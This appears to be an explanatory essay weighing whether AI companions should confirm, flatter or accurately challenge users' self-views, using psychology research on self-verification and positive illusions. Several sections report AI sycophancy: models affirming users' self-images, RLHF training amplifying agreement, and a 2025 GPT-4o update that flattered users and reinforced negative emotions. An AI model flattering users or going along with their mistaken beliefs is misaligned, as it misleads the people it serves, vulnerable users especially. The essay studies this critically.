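# Should an AI Companion Confirm or Challenge How Users See Themselves?

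## Self-views, feedback and AI companions

People form beliefs about their own traits, abilities and worth partly from how friends, partners and managers react to them over the years. Psychologists call these beliefs, such as "I am disorganised" or "I am good with children", self-views. Many people now also describe themselves to chatbots, which answer at any hour and often keep a record of earlier conversations. The three main views on how a chatbot should respond are that it should confirm the user's self-view, offer a more favourable one, or tell the user the truth as far as it can judge.

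Suppose one user tells a companion app "I'm a terrible friend" and another tells it "I'm the only competent person at work". In earlier chats, the first user mentioned cancelling on the same friend three times this month, but also driving another friend to hospital at six in the morning. The second mentioned catching two billing errors that everyone else had missed, but also that their own plan for a project fell apart and a colleague rescued it.

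| Kind of reply | To "I'm a terrible friend" | To "I'm the only competent person at work" |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | "It does sound as if you let people down." | "You really are the one holding that office together." |
| Favourable | "You're a wonderful friend. Anyone would be lucky to have you." | "They don't deserve you. You should be running the place." |
| Accurate | "Three cancellations in a month may well have hurt her. But you also got up before dawn to take someone to hospital, and terrible friends don't usually do that." | "You caught two errors nobody else saw. But a colleague saved your project, so you can't be the only one." |

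For the office worker, a confirming reply and a favourable one are nearly the same, so it would be hard to tell whether an app was designed to confirm this user's self-view or to flatter. The two replies are opposites for the self-critical friend, so an app has to give one or the other.

The harshest line in the table, "It does sound as if you let people down", agrees with what the first user said. The accurate reply disputes that self-view and is much kinder. A challenge is any response that questions a self-view or offers evidence against it, so it can encourage a more positive self-view as easily as a more negative one. For the office worker, the challenge stings and the agreement feels nice, but only until the worker goes in on Monday and treats a capable colleague as a fool.

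The accurate reply depends on the facts, so it need not fall halfway between the other two. If the first user had spent ten years borrowing money from friends and vanishing, it would be very close to the confirming reply. Here the app has only the user's own account of the facts.

### What people want to hear, and what is true

The psychologist William B. Swann Jr. proposed in 1983 that people want others to see them as they see themselves. In this process, called self-verification, people seek or prefer feedback that matches their existing self-view, even when that view is negative. According to Swann's encyclopedia entry *Self-Verification*, people form self-views to predict how others will respond to them and to know how to act. They come to rely on these predictions and want to preserve them, so they look for feedback that confirms them.

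Self-enhancement is the simpler idea that people seek or prefer favourable feedback, whatever they already believe about themselves. Feedback is accurate when it matches independent evidence about the person, whether or not the person believes or likes it.

The overlap in the office worker's case makes research difficult. Someone who thinks they are organised and enjoys hearing so could want confirmation or a compliment. Critics of self-verification cite hundreds of studies in which people preferred praise to criticism, but Swann replies that most people have fairly positive self-views, so this preference fits both theories equally well. Researchers can separate the two motives only in people with negative self-views, which makes the self-critical friend the more informative of the two users.

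Even for people who think well of themselves, the overlap can fail when feedback is much more positive than their self-views. Swann notes that people with moderately positive self-views pull away from spouses who rate them exceptionally highly. Even the office worker might find "You should be running the place" too strong to accept.

Self-esteem is a person's overall evaluation of their own worth, so someone can like themselves and still believe, perhaps correctly, that they are bad at keeping in touch. Swann adds that people with high self-esteem also seek out negative evaluations of their particular flaws. "I'm a terrible friend" is therefore weak evidence of low self-esteem. The speaker might be in serious distress, or might be cheerful and honest about being forgetful.

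All of this describes what people want, but it doesn't establish what a companion ought to give them. A person may be worse off for getting the confirmation they prefer, or better off for hearing a truth they dislike.

### Acknowledging a feeling and endorsing a claim

A companion can acknowledge a feeling ("It sounds as if you feel awful about cancelling on her") without endorsing a claim ("You're right, you are a terrible friend"). Both of the accurate replies in the table could open with some sympathy and be just as accurate. The office worker may really be exhausted and fed up, even if the colleagues are fine.

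People say that a friend or a chatbot "validates" them when they mean either acknowledgement or endorsement. In a survey of Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 55% agreed that AI validates their feelings, while 35% said it sometimes agrees with them too much. The questions don't separate the two meanings, so the first figure can't be read as acknowledgement and the second as endorsement. One respondent said that ChatGPT had validated their feelings "with reasoning" after they told it about arguments with a boyfriend over how often to have sex. Giving reasons that support one side of an argument comes close to taking that side.

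An AI can also endorse users while disagreeing with what they say. Sycophancy usually means an AI's tendency to agree with or praise users when the evidence doesn't warrant it, and early research mostly looked for it in agreement with factual claims. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that this approach misses a lot, and introduced the term social sycophancy for cases where a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong". A model that replies that they did nothing wrong contradicts them but still tells them what they were hoping to hear. The favourable reply to the self-critical friend works the same way, and a test that only counted agreement would score "You're a wonderful friend" as healthy pushback.

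A model can also affirm a user's view without saying so. If a user describes a situation one-sidedly and asks what to do next, a model that goes straight to practical suggestions leaves that view unchallenged. Cheng and colleagues recognised this as implicit affirmation but excluded it from their main measure. They counted only explicit endorsement and still found that models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did.

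### Who talks to AI about themselves

An AI companion here means a conversational AI that someone uses for ongoing personal talk or support. Some companies sell products for this purpose, such as Replika, which launched in 2017 and lets users name a character, design its appearance and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. A personalised assistant is a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, that adapts to one person through a stored memory of past conversations or instructions the user has written.

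In practice, people use companion apps and general-purpose assistants in overlapping ways. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, and interviewed 30 people. Replika users leaned towards emotional uses and ChatGPT users towards practical ones, as the marketing would suggest, but people also used Replika for help with writing and confided in ChatGPT. How an AI should talk to people about themselves therefore depends more on what they are using it for than on how the product is labelled.

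When an AI companion refers back to earlier conversations, users can come to feel known by it. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people, all recruited through Reddit forums about AI companions, and several described this feeling. One said the AI could be "a more accurate mirror" than a therapist because the user held nothing back and could talk to it for hours. That may be so, but the AI has only the user's own account to go on. Another participant had grown more confident but couldn't say whether the cause was working through psychological problems or "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give", and researchers also have trouble separating the two.

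How many people use AI companions depends heavily on what counts as use. By June 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots for any purpose, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Elon University put companion users at 27% of American adults who use the internet. That count is generous because it includes anyone who had done at least one of seven things with a chatbot in the past six months, such as amusing themselves. Two-thirds of the group had used a chatbot for amusement, but far fewer had asked for advice on personal matters (38%), discussed their feelings (32%) or turned to AI when lonely (20%).

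In the survey's full tables (Rainie and Husser 2026, also titled *The Rise of AI Companions*), 21% of companion users said they use AI to explore their identity and sense of self-worth. That is about 6% of internet-using adults, or millions of people. Among companion users, the share was 29% for the least sociable and 18% for the most sociable. If that gap is real, users with fewer friends to offer a second opinion are more likely to bring questions of self-worth to a chatbot.

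Younger people seem to use AI more for advice and companionship. In a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

### Where sycophancy comes from

Much of the flattery in AI models is an unintended result of a standard stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes several replies to the same message, and people choose the ones they prefer. The developer uses those choices to train a second system, a reward model, to predict which replies people will like, then adjusts the original model to produce more replies that score well. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference along with the good ones.

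Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. Take messages in which the user has got something wrong, and sort the possible replies into those that agree with the mistake and those that correct it. When the training pressure is weak, their result comes down to

change in rate of agreeing ≈ β × p(1 − p) × gap

where p is the share of replies that agreed before this training, the gap is the average score of agreeing replies minus the average score of correcting ones, and β is how hard the training pushes. Say the model agreed 40% of the time, agreeing replies score half a point higher, and β is 1. The change is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.12, so the model now agrees about 52% of the time. If the gap is negative, the same training makes the model more honest.

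Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per question. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest.

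These were trivia-style questions with an answer key, which a self-view like "I'm a terrible friend" doesn't have. The formula gives some reason to expect the problem to be worse for self-views. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when a model is sure of the facts and rarely goes along with the mistake, and largest when the model is equally likely to go along with it or not. A model can be sure about the capital of France, but it can hardly be sure whether somebody is a good friend. This is an extrapolation that the paper didn't test.

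Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when users grade replies to their own messages, because people favour answers that match their beliefs. This is the case when a user gives a thumbs-up to a reply about their own character. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concluded that the changes had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users in the small trial before launch had liked the new version, and OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

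OpenAI described the faulty behaviour as flattery, but also as validating doubts and reinforcing negative emotions. That covers both telling the office worker they are brilliant and telling the self-critical friend they are right to feel ashamed. Training on approval leads a model to flatter users or confirm their self-views, depending on which they reward, and it is far from obvious which one people with negative self-views reward.

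### Two measures of effect size

Researchers who study feedback and relationships report most of their results as one of two numbers. The correlation coefficient, r, measures how strongly two things go together across people. It runs from −1 (one falls in perfect step as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (both rise in perfect step). Suppose the correlation were 0.2 between how closely a partner's view of someone matches that person's self-view and how happy that person is in the relationship. Of every 100 people with an above-average match, about 56 would also be happier than average and 44 would not, compared with an even split if the two were unrelated.

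The other number, d, measures the difference between two groups. It is the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If scores on a self-esteem questionnaire have a standard deviation of 5 points, a d of 0.2 is a gap of one point. The average person in the higher group would score above about 58% of the lower group. Psychologists usually call this a small effect, and nobody would notice it by meeting one person from each group.

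With two groups of equal size, an r of 0.2 corresponds to a d of about 0.4, so it is roughly twice as large an effect as a d of 0.2.

Neither number is enough to identify a cause. When an experimenter assigns people to groups at random, a difference larger than chance would produce is good evidence that the treatment caused it. A correlation in a survey doesn't show which thing affected the other. The young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend were lonelier, and Gault reports that Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led these young people to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

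## The case for confirming how people see themselves

Swann's theory offers two reasons why people want others to see them as they see themselves, and both apply to a companion that someone talks to every day. In *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989) call the first reason epistemic, meaning that it concerns knowledge. They compare a stable self-view to a ship's rudder, because it makes people confident that they can steer through social life. Feedback that fits the self-view adds to this confidence. Contradictory feedback makes people afraid that they don't know themselves and so could be wrong about a lot else.

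The second reason is pragmatic. People get on more smoothly when each treats the other as the person they claim to be. Others may patronise someone they underestimate, or expect more than the person can deliver if they overestimate them. For example, an employee who knows they miss deadlines may be glad of a manager who also knows it and sends reminders. A manager who thinks the same employee is very well organised might leave them to prepare the annual accounts unsupervised.

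Whenever a companion gives advice, it has to decide whether to accept the user's view of themselves. Someone who writes "I'm disorganised, help me plan my week" needs a short list with plenty of slack. If the app insists that they are more organised than they think and gives them fourteen tasks, they will fall behind early in the week. It is useful to have people around who know your weaknesses, even if you wish you didn't have them.

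*The Trouble with Change* (Swann, 1997) argues that people work to preserve any self-view they are confident of, whether or not it is well founded. This makes the theory quite general, but it also leads to the most serious objection to using the theory as a guide for companions.

### The feedback people ask for

Swann and his co-authors first checked that people have both good and bad self-views to confirm. They had 486 undergraduates rate themselves on intellectual ability, sport, looks, art and music, and social skills. Among students with very low self-esteem, 80% rated themselves above average in at least one of these areas, while 65% of those with very high self-esteem rated themselves below average in at least one.

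In the first experiment, 43 women tried out a fake computer program that they believed could analyse personality. Each woman ranked the five attributes by how much she wanted the computer's feedback on them. Then, for each attribute, she picked two questions out of six for the computer to answer. Three of the six were about strengths ("What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?") and three were about weaknesses ("In the area of sports, what is this person's largest problem?").

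The main analysis covered the 20 women who rated themselves clearly high on one attribute and clearly low on another. Half of them most wanted to hear about their best attribute, and only one most wanted to hear about her worst. But the questions they picked depended on the attribute:

| | Questions seeking praise (average) | Questions seeking criticism (average) |
|---|---|---|
| About their best attribute | 1.30 | 0.70 |
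| About their worst attribute | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Their self-esteem made no clear difference to these choices. So it seems people would rather talk about their strengths, but when the conversation turns to something they think they are bad at, they don't want to hear that they are good at it.

The evidence for the second half of that is weaker than it looks in the table. If these women had no real preference for criticism of their worst attribute, chance would still produce a gap this large about 5.6% of the time, just over psychologists' usual 5% cutoff. In the full group, the women picked equal numbers of each kind of question about their worst attribute, and nearly a third thought even that attribute was fairly good. Swann and colleagues concluded that only people with quite negative self-views prefer unfavourable feedback.

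People might be willing to ask a machine for criticism but afraid to ask someone they live with, so the researchers ran the second study with 48 pairs of college roommates and told students that their roommates would supply the answers. The pattern was the same. Students who asked for more unfavourable feedback also had roommates who thought less of them and were less keen to keep sharing a room, though the researchers couldn't say whether the requests had caused this. A chatbot doesn't tire of users or leave them, so they can keep asking it for criticism for as long as they like.

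The third study tested the two motives against each other. Each of 26 students read evaluations that supposedly came from three strangers, and chose whom to get to know. One stranger had praised the student's best attribute, one had criticised the worst, and one had praised the worst. Students preferred the first stranger to each of the others by 22 to 4. When the choice was between the other two, 16 of the 26 chose the critic. If students had no preference between those two, 16 or more would still choose the critic about one time in six by chance.

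These three studies alone would be a weak basis for designing anything. But by 1997, Swann had counted more than a dozen replications, from several laboratories, of the finding that people with negative self-views seek unfavourable feedback and partners who think poorly of them. Kwang and Swann later combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. These findings don't mean that people enjoy the criticism they ask for. Swann and colleagues cite experiments in which people with negative self-views felt as bad after unfavourable feedback as anyone else did.

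### Why anyone would pick the critic

If criticism hurts, people who choose it must be getting something else from it. To find out what, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992), in *Why People Self-Verify*, had people think aloud while they chose whether to interact with someone who had evaluated them favourably or someone who had evaluated them unfavourably. The researchers then analysed the reasons people gave.

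People with negative self-views tended to choose the critic, but with mixed feelings. *The Saboteur Within*, a chapter by Ashokkumar and Swann on why praise can backfire, quotes one participant who liked the favourable evaluation but wasn't sure it was correct, and chose the critic, who "seems to know more about me". Another said the critic's view was close to their own. The 1992 study concluded that people with positive self-views chose their admirers partly for the pleasure of praise and partly for confirmation. Epistemic reasons best explained the choices of people with negative self-views.

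People don't always know why they choose things, so their recorded explanations are only moderately good evidence. But a 1990 experiment by Swann and others supported a similar conclusion without asking for reasons. The researchers made some participants choose in a hurry or while rehearsing a phone number. Under those conditions, even people with negative self-views chose the admirer. Once they could pay full attention, they switched to the critic. Recognising a compliment takes almost no thought, but checking it against a self-view takes a little longer, and for people with negative self-views the compliment loses its appeal only after that check.

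If the same thing happens with chatbots, it complicates the use of thumbs-up ratings in training. A user who taps the button right after reading "You're a wonderful friend" may be recording their first reaction. An hour later, they may decide that the app has no idea who they are.

### Spouses, employers and colleagues

In a 1994 study, Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon surveyed 176 married and dating couples, who have more at stake than strangers in a laboratory. Partners rated themselves and each other on qualities such as intelligence, and also rated the relationship. According to *The self and identity negotiation* (Swann, 2005), married people were most intimate with spouses who saw them as they saw themselves, even when that view was negative. Dating people in the same study were most intimate with partners who thought highly of them, regardless of how they saw themselves. An earlier study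 by Swann and colleagues found that married people with a low opinion of themselves were more committed when their spouse shared that opinion than when their spouse admired them.

A survey like this can't establish that being understood makes people feel close. Closeness might instead lead people to adopt their spouse's opinion of them, or help the spouse know them better. McNulty and Swann found some evidence against the first possibility when they followed college roommates over a semester. Students got their roommates to see them as they saw themselves more than they adopted their roommates' first impressions.

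The contrast between marriage and dating has at least two plausible explanations. Ashokkumar and Swann think that people who are dating worry mainly about whether the relationship will last, and start to want confirmation once they are confident that the partner will stay. In their view, dating carries a higher rejection risk, meaning that a negative evaluation is more likely to signal that the evaluator will end the relationship. Swann also suggests that praise which contradicts a self-view bothers people only when it comes from someone who should know them better.

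A study of wages supports this second explanation. Schroeder, Josephs and Swann measured the self-esteem of 7,758 college students and used employment records from 1994 to 1999 to see who stayed in their jobs. For the first two years, self-esteem made no difference to how people responded to their pay. After that, people with high self-esteem were more likely to stay if their wages rose, while people with low self-esteem tended to leave if their wages rose and stay if they didn't. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how able people thought they were. Because this is only a substitute for measuring ability directly, it doesn't completely rule out the possibility that the people who left were bad at their jobs.

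The two explanations make different predictions about AI companions. If the risk of rejection is the right explanation, users should want confirmation from the first day, because an app won't leave a user it rates poorly. If credibility is the right explanation, users should accept praise at first and tolerate it less as the app stores more information about them. If a user has told the app about cancelled dinners for a year and it still calls them a wonderful friend, it is either ignoring that information or giving dishonest praise.

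Being understood also seems to help people work together. Swann, Milton and Polzer followed business students in study groups for a semester. In groups whose members came to see each person as that person saw themselves, students felt more connected to the group and did better on creative tasks, such as devising a marketing plan. This held for negative self-views as well as positive ones. Swann's explanation is that people who feel understood are more willing to offer unusual ideas. The researchers didn't control who understood whom, so working well together may also have helped members understand one another.

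### A model of what contradiction does to trust

Most of this evidence concerns what people want. *Self-verification and the perceived reliability of uncertain feedback sources* (Markant, 2025) gives an argument for confirmation that would apply even to someone who wanted only the truth. When you hear a claim about yourself, you are unsure both whether it is true and whether the person making it is good at judging you. In Markant's model, people update both beliefs at once using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

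The model makes two simplifications. People either have a trait or they don't, and a source is either perfectly reliable or guesses at random:

| | Reliable source | Guessing source |
|---|---|---|
| You have the trait | Always says you have it | Says you have it half the time |
| You don't have the trait | Never says you have it | Says you have it half the time |

Write *a* for how likely you think it is that you have the trait, and *r* for how likely you think it is that the source is reliable. Suppose the source now tells you that you don't have it. The two beliefs become

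new trust = r(1 − a) ÷ [r(1 − a) + ½(1 − r)]

new belief in the trait = ½a(1 − r) ÷ [r(1 − a) + ½(1 − r)]

Markant explored the model through computer simulations. The example here is a hand calculation from the same assumptions, not one of Markant's results. The user is 90% sure of being a terrible friend and thinks a new app has a 50% chance of being a good judge. The app says they are not a terrible friend. Either the app is reliable and the user is wrong, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, or the app is guessing and happened to guess "no", which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Trust in the app therefore drops from 0.5 to 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.17, while the belief in being a terrible friend falls only from 0.9 to 0.75.

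The same reply has very different effects on users who start in different places:

| Belief before | Trust before | Belief after the contradiction | Trust after the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

One contradiction from a trusted source is enough to make a user doubt a firm belief, but one from an unfamiliar source mostly convinces the user that the app is useless. The last row covers a self-view that the user was never very sure of, which even an unfamiliar source can change without losing much trust.

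A source can build that trust by agreeing with people about other things. Each time it confirms a trait that the user is 90% sure of, the odds that it is reliable rise by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. Four confirmations raise trust from 0.5 to 0.91. Contradicting an equally firm belief divides the odds by five, so it takes nearly three confirmations to make up for it. An app that starts by recognising what users already know about themselves can therefore have some effect when it disagrees with them later, but users may never take it seriously if it disagrees in the first message.

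Unfortunately, an app gains just as much trust by agreeing with a user who is wrong, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the user really is a terrible friend. Its agreement also pushes the mistaken belief from 0.9 to 0.96. After four compliments, the office worker who thinks everyone else is incompetent would trust the app at 0.91, even though it knows nothing about the office. The worker would then be inclined to believe it on a question they were less sure of, such as whether to go over the manager's head.

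The model also leaves out the source that matters most for chatbots, one that agrees with whatever the user says. Agreement from such a source is no evidence that the user is right. A user who considered this possibility would have good reason to trust the app less after it agreed, because agreement is more likely from a sycophant than from a reliable judge, who would agree only when the user is right. Early confirmation can therefore make users more willing to listen to an app only if they think it might have disagreed. More than a third of companion users in Elon University's survey already thought that AI sometimes agrees with them too much.

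### The experiment with an "AI model"

Markant also tested the main prediction on people, using feedback that appeared to come from an AI. The 156 adults in the analysis rated themselves on 16 traits, then wrote answers of at least 500 characters to three questions like those in a job interview. They believed an AI model would use the answers to predict their personalities, but Markant set the predictions from their own ratings. One group saw four predictions that all matched their self-ratings, and another saw four that all contradicted them. The traits were either central to most people's idea of themselves, such as "respectful" and "rude", or less central, such as "versatile" and "finicky".

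Participants rated the AI's reliability from 0 to 100 before and after seeing its predictions. Those who saw matching predictions trusted it more afterward than those who saw contradictions. Both matching and contradictory predictions had larger effects when they concerned central traits. For example, telling people they were not respectful reduced their trust in the AI more than telling them they were not versatile. People who saw matching predictions were also more interested in hearing more of them.

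This is good evidence that users judge an AI partly by whether it agrees with them. But most participants thought well of themselves, so the predictions that matched their self-views were also flattering, and it is much less clear that participants were responding to confirmation itself. Markant acknowledges this and suggests targeting negative self-views in future work. The experiment measured trust and interest but not whether anyone's self-view changed, so the claim that a trusted AI can go on to change a firm belief is still only a prediction of the model.

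### When an expert disagrees

The listener in Markant's model wants accurate information, not confirmation, and discounts sources that seem inaccurate. Gregg (2008) had made a similar argument against Swann's theory. On Gregg's account, people with negative self-views ask for criticism only because they think it is more likely to be informative.

If that is right, people should stop preferring confirmation when the contradiction comes from someone they have good reason to believe. *Says Who?* (Szumowska, Wójcik and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two preregistered studies with 342 adults. Participants had either positive or negative views of their social skills, and feedback contradicting those views came from either a student or an experienced psychologist. People preferred confirming feedback when the contradicting feedback came from a student. When it came from a psychologist, the preference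 disappeared, and in the first study it reversed. In the second study, the preference also depended on how much authority people gave to psychologists and to themselves.

*Me, myself and I*, a Science in Poland article about the research, points out that if people only wanted confirmation, nobody's opinion of themselves could change. But people do change how they see themselves, sometimes after a single conversation with a good teacher.

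This result seems to conflict with Swann's argument that contradictions are most troubling when they come from a credible source. On that view, people with low self-esteem should avoid a psychologist's praise more than a student's. The two may still be compatible. In the worked example, a contradiction from a trusted source cut a belief from 0.9 to 0.32, and news that changes your opinion of yourself that much could be both well worth hearing and very unsettling. Szumowska and colleagues also had people choose among pieces of feedback, while the people in the studies of marriages and jobs had to keep dealing with the evaluator. Someone might want to know what a psychologist thinks of them without wanting to see that psychologist every day.

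How a companion should behave depends on which account is right. If people need confirmation for its own sake, a companion should keep providing it for as long as the relationship lasts. If they mainly want a source they can believe, confirmation is just one way to become credible, and an app could do as well by being accurate about things users can check. The second account fits the experiments on sources better, but it is less able to explain why people would leave a job because of a pay rise.

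Users probably differ in whether they treat an AI's view of them like a student's or like a psychologist's. In Eom and Renner's interviews, one person thought an AI could reflect people more accurately than a therapist, and someone like that might take it seriously when an AI contradicts how they see themselves. The participants in Markant's experiment, who had only just encountered their "AI model", rated it lower after four short sentences.

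### Preserving a harsh self-view

The obvious objection is that a companion that agrees someone is worthless will help to keep them thinking so. Swann himself makes this case in *The Trouble with Change*, where he describes a woman who enters therapy to get rid of her self-doubt, begins to take some pride in her strengths, and then goes home to a husband who despises her. In 1985, he and Predmore had found that a partner can undo the effect of outside feedback in this way. They gave one member of each couple an evaluation that contradicted their self-view, then measured how much the self-view had changed. People who sat with a partner who saw them as they saw themselves hardly changed, whether their self-view was positive or negative.

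An AI companion could easily have the same effect as the husband, even if it is much more polite. If a user's sister tells them on Sunday that they have been a great friend to her, and that night the app agrees that they let everyone down, her remark may have no effect. Clinically depressed people are especially likely to seek out negative evaluations, so the users whom this agreement could harm most may also ask for it most often.

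Swann replies that the damage depends largely on who confirms the self-view. Spouses tend to feel that a partner's failings reflect on them, so a spouse who agrees that you are hopeless is often getting ready to reject you. Therapists have no such stake, and can agree that a patient has a flaw while making it plain that they accept the patient anyway. Swann cites a 1992 study in which Finn and Tonsager built warm relationships with people waiting for therapy and then gave them feedback that confirmed their self-views. Some of the feedback was harsh, telling them that they were depressed, angry or obsessional. Two weeks later, they had higher self-esteem and were functioning better than a comparison group that had received attention from the examiner but no feedback. Swann summed up their reaction as "you seem to know all my shortcomings but still like me".

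Swann thinks this helped because people felt they were good at knowing themselves, and felt less alone because someone had taken the trouble to understand them. He may be right, but the feedback was based on a standard personality test, so it probably matched both their self-views and independent evidence about them. The study therefore supports accurate feedback about as well as it supports confirmation. An app that agrees with "I'm a terrible friend" on the user's word alone isn't giving the kind of feedback the study tested.

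Swann also describes a way to change people by using their resistance. He and his colleagues asked conservatives questions so extreme that even they objected, such as "Why do you think men always make better bosses than women?" After hearing themselves object, the conservatives moved towards more liberal views. Some therapists similarly call an unassertive patient a complete doormat, hoping the patient will stand up to them. This technique is hard to recommend for a chatbot because it works only if the speaker overstates the flaw on purpose, and a user who agrees with the insult is left worse off than before.

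Ashokkumar and Swann suggest a gentler approach that combines confirmation with praise. A companion could tell a user who feels like a terrible friend, "You did cancel on her three times, and I can see why you feel bad about it. You're also someone who'll get up before dawn to drive a friend to hospital." The first sentence shows that the app has understood the complaint, so the user has less reason to dismiss the second. The reply confirms the cancellations without agreeing that the user is a terrible friend, and an app aiming only for accuracy would say much the same. Ashokkumar and Swann say that careful framing of praise has so far produced only short-term benefits, and that researchers still know very little about how to raise self-esteem permanently.

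## The case for seeing people more favourably than they see themselves

An AI companion could also treat its users as better people than they think they are. Some people defend this because they think a generous opinion is good in itself, making people happier and relationships stronger even if nobody changes. Others think people grow into the good opinion that someone close to them holds. These two views lead to different replies when a user says "I'm a terrible friend". If generosity is good in itself, the app can simply call the user a wonderful friend, but if the aim is growth, it has to find out what kind of friend the user wants to be, and perhaps help them rearrange a dinner they cancelled.

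### Idealised partners

The best-known evidence for seeing people generously comes from research on couples. In *The Benefits of Positive Illusions*, Murray, Holmes and Griffin (1996) studied 98 dating couples and 82 older couples, most of them married. Everyone rated themselves, their partner, the typical partner and their ideal partner from 1 to 9 on 21 traits, such as "patient", "witty", "lazy" and "moody". They also rated how happy they were with the relationship.

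Murray and colleagues had no objective measure of traits such as patience, so they compared each person's rating of their partner with the partner's self-rating. By this standard, a woman idealises her husband if she sees virtues in him that he doesn't see in himself. They considered this a cautious test because most people already rate themselves generously. But it means that an "illusion" in this study is a disagreement between two people, and the wife may be right.

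People in the mostly married group rated their partners 6.51 on average, while those partners rated themselves 6.24, so the typical illusion was slight (d of roughly 0.3). Dating women were more generous, rating their boyfriends 0.84 points higher than the boyfriends rated themselves. Dating men rated their girlfriends about as highly as the girlfriends rated themselves, which was already very high.

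Happier people tended to idealise their partners and to have partners who idealised them. The table shows the estimated difference in satisfaction, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in how favourably one partner saw the other. The estimates hold both people's self-ratings constant.

| | Mostly married couples | Dating couples |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking highly of your partner | 0.34 | 0.53 |
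| Having a partner who thinks highly of you | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Seeing a partner favourably is more strongly linked to the admirer's own satisfaction than to the partner's. Part of this difference may come from the method, because for the stronger link the same person rated both the partner and their own satisfaction. If the difference is real, it weakens the case for an admiring app, because users would be the ones admired and only the weaker link could apply to them.

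Murray and colleagues treat the second row as the benefit of having a partner who idealises you. Their numbers also fit a simpler account. Leaving out the other factors in their model, they estimated

satisfaction = b × (your partner's opinion of you) + c × (your opinion of yourself)

If people were happy because their partners overrated them, c would be negative and about as large as b, since a lower opinion of yourself would widen the gap. But b was 0.20 and c was 0.01 in the mostly married group, while b was 0.24 and c was −0.06 in the dating group. Neither value of c was reliably different from zero. So people were happier when their partners thought highly of them, and it made little difference whether they thought as highly of themselves.

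These results conflict with Swann's finding that married people feel closest to spouses who confirm their self-views. Murray and colleagues looked for that pattern and didn't find it. Even people with low self-esteem tended to be happier with partners who thought well of them. The researchers suggested that confirmation might matter more for abilities that everyone can see. A woman who remembers years of accidents in gym class would get little from her husband's praise of her athletic skill. But if she worries that her shyness makes her seem cold, she might be comforted to hear that she is warm.

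The study gave this suggestion little support, although it is sensible and being a good friend is more like being warm than being good at sport. Admiration went with satisfaction even for the most public traits on the list, such as intelligence and wit, and also among 56 dating couples who filled in Swann's own questionnaire.

Murray and colleagues thought that happiness probably also leads couples to idealise each other. For *The Self-Fulfilling Nature of Positive Illusions in Romantic Relationships* (1996), they assessed dating couples three times over a year. The couples who idealised each other most were the most likely to stay together, even if they had conflicts and doubts. Those who idealised each other more at the start also reported larger gains in satisfaction. Over the year, people came to share their partners' flattering view of them, as the argument from growth would predict.

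Idealisation also seems to go with lasting happiness after the wedding. *Tempting Fate or Inviting Happiness?* reports a three-year study of newlyweds. Satisfaction fell markedly on average, but the people who had idealised their partners most at the start showed no decline. Some of them may simply have married considerate people, which gave them good reason both to admire their partners and to stay happy.

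All three studies measured what partners thought of each other, not how often they complimented each other. A wife who thinks highly of her husband might trust him with her savings, or take his side when her mother complains about him. A chatbot can write "You're a wonderful friend" as often as anyone likes, but we can't tell from these studies how much that helps without the rest of the relationship.

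### Flattering views of oneself

A companion might also do users good by helping them think better of themselves. In *Illusion and well being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) challenged the common view that mental health depends on seeing oneself accurately. They argued that most people overrate themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. They thought these illusions help people to be happy, care about others and do productive work. For example, someone who overestimates their chances of finishing a novel may write more of it than they otherwise would.

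Taylor and Brown thought that other people help maintain these illusions by filtering out a lot of bad news. Friends rarely tell you that your speech was dull, for example. An app that softened every criticism would be another such filter.

One problem is that people who claim to be better than average may be right. According to Taylor (2003), a 1995 paper by Colvin, Block and Funder therefore compared people's descriptions of themselves with the opinions of trained examiners or friends. It reported three studies, two of which followed people over time. To independent judges, people who described themselves more favourably than these observers did seemed poorly adjusted. The two long-term studies found signs of poor social skills both five years before and five years after the inflated self-views were measured. The researchers concluded that accurate self-views may be essential to mental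 health after all.

In *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* (1994), Taylor and Brown replied to an earlier critique by Colvin and Block. They objected that the critique concentrated on a small part of their argument, and they repeated that believing you are capable helps you work, even if the belief is somewhat illusory. This is plausible for someone starting a novel, but it doesn't explain why Colvin, Block and Funder's participants made such a poor impression on others.

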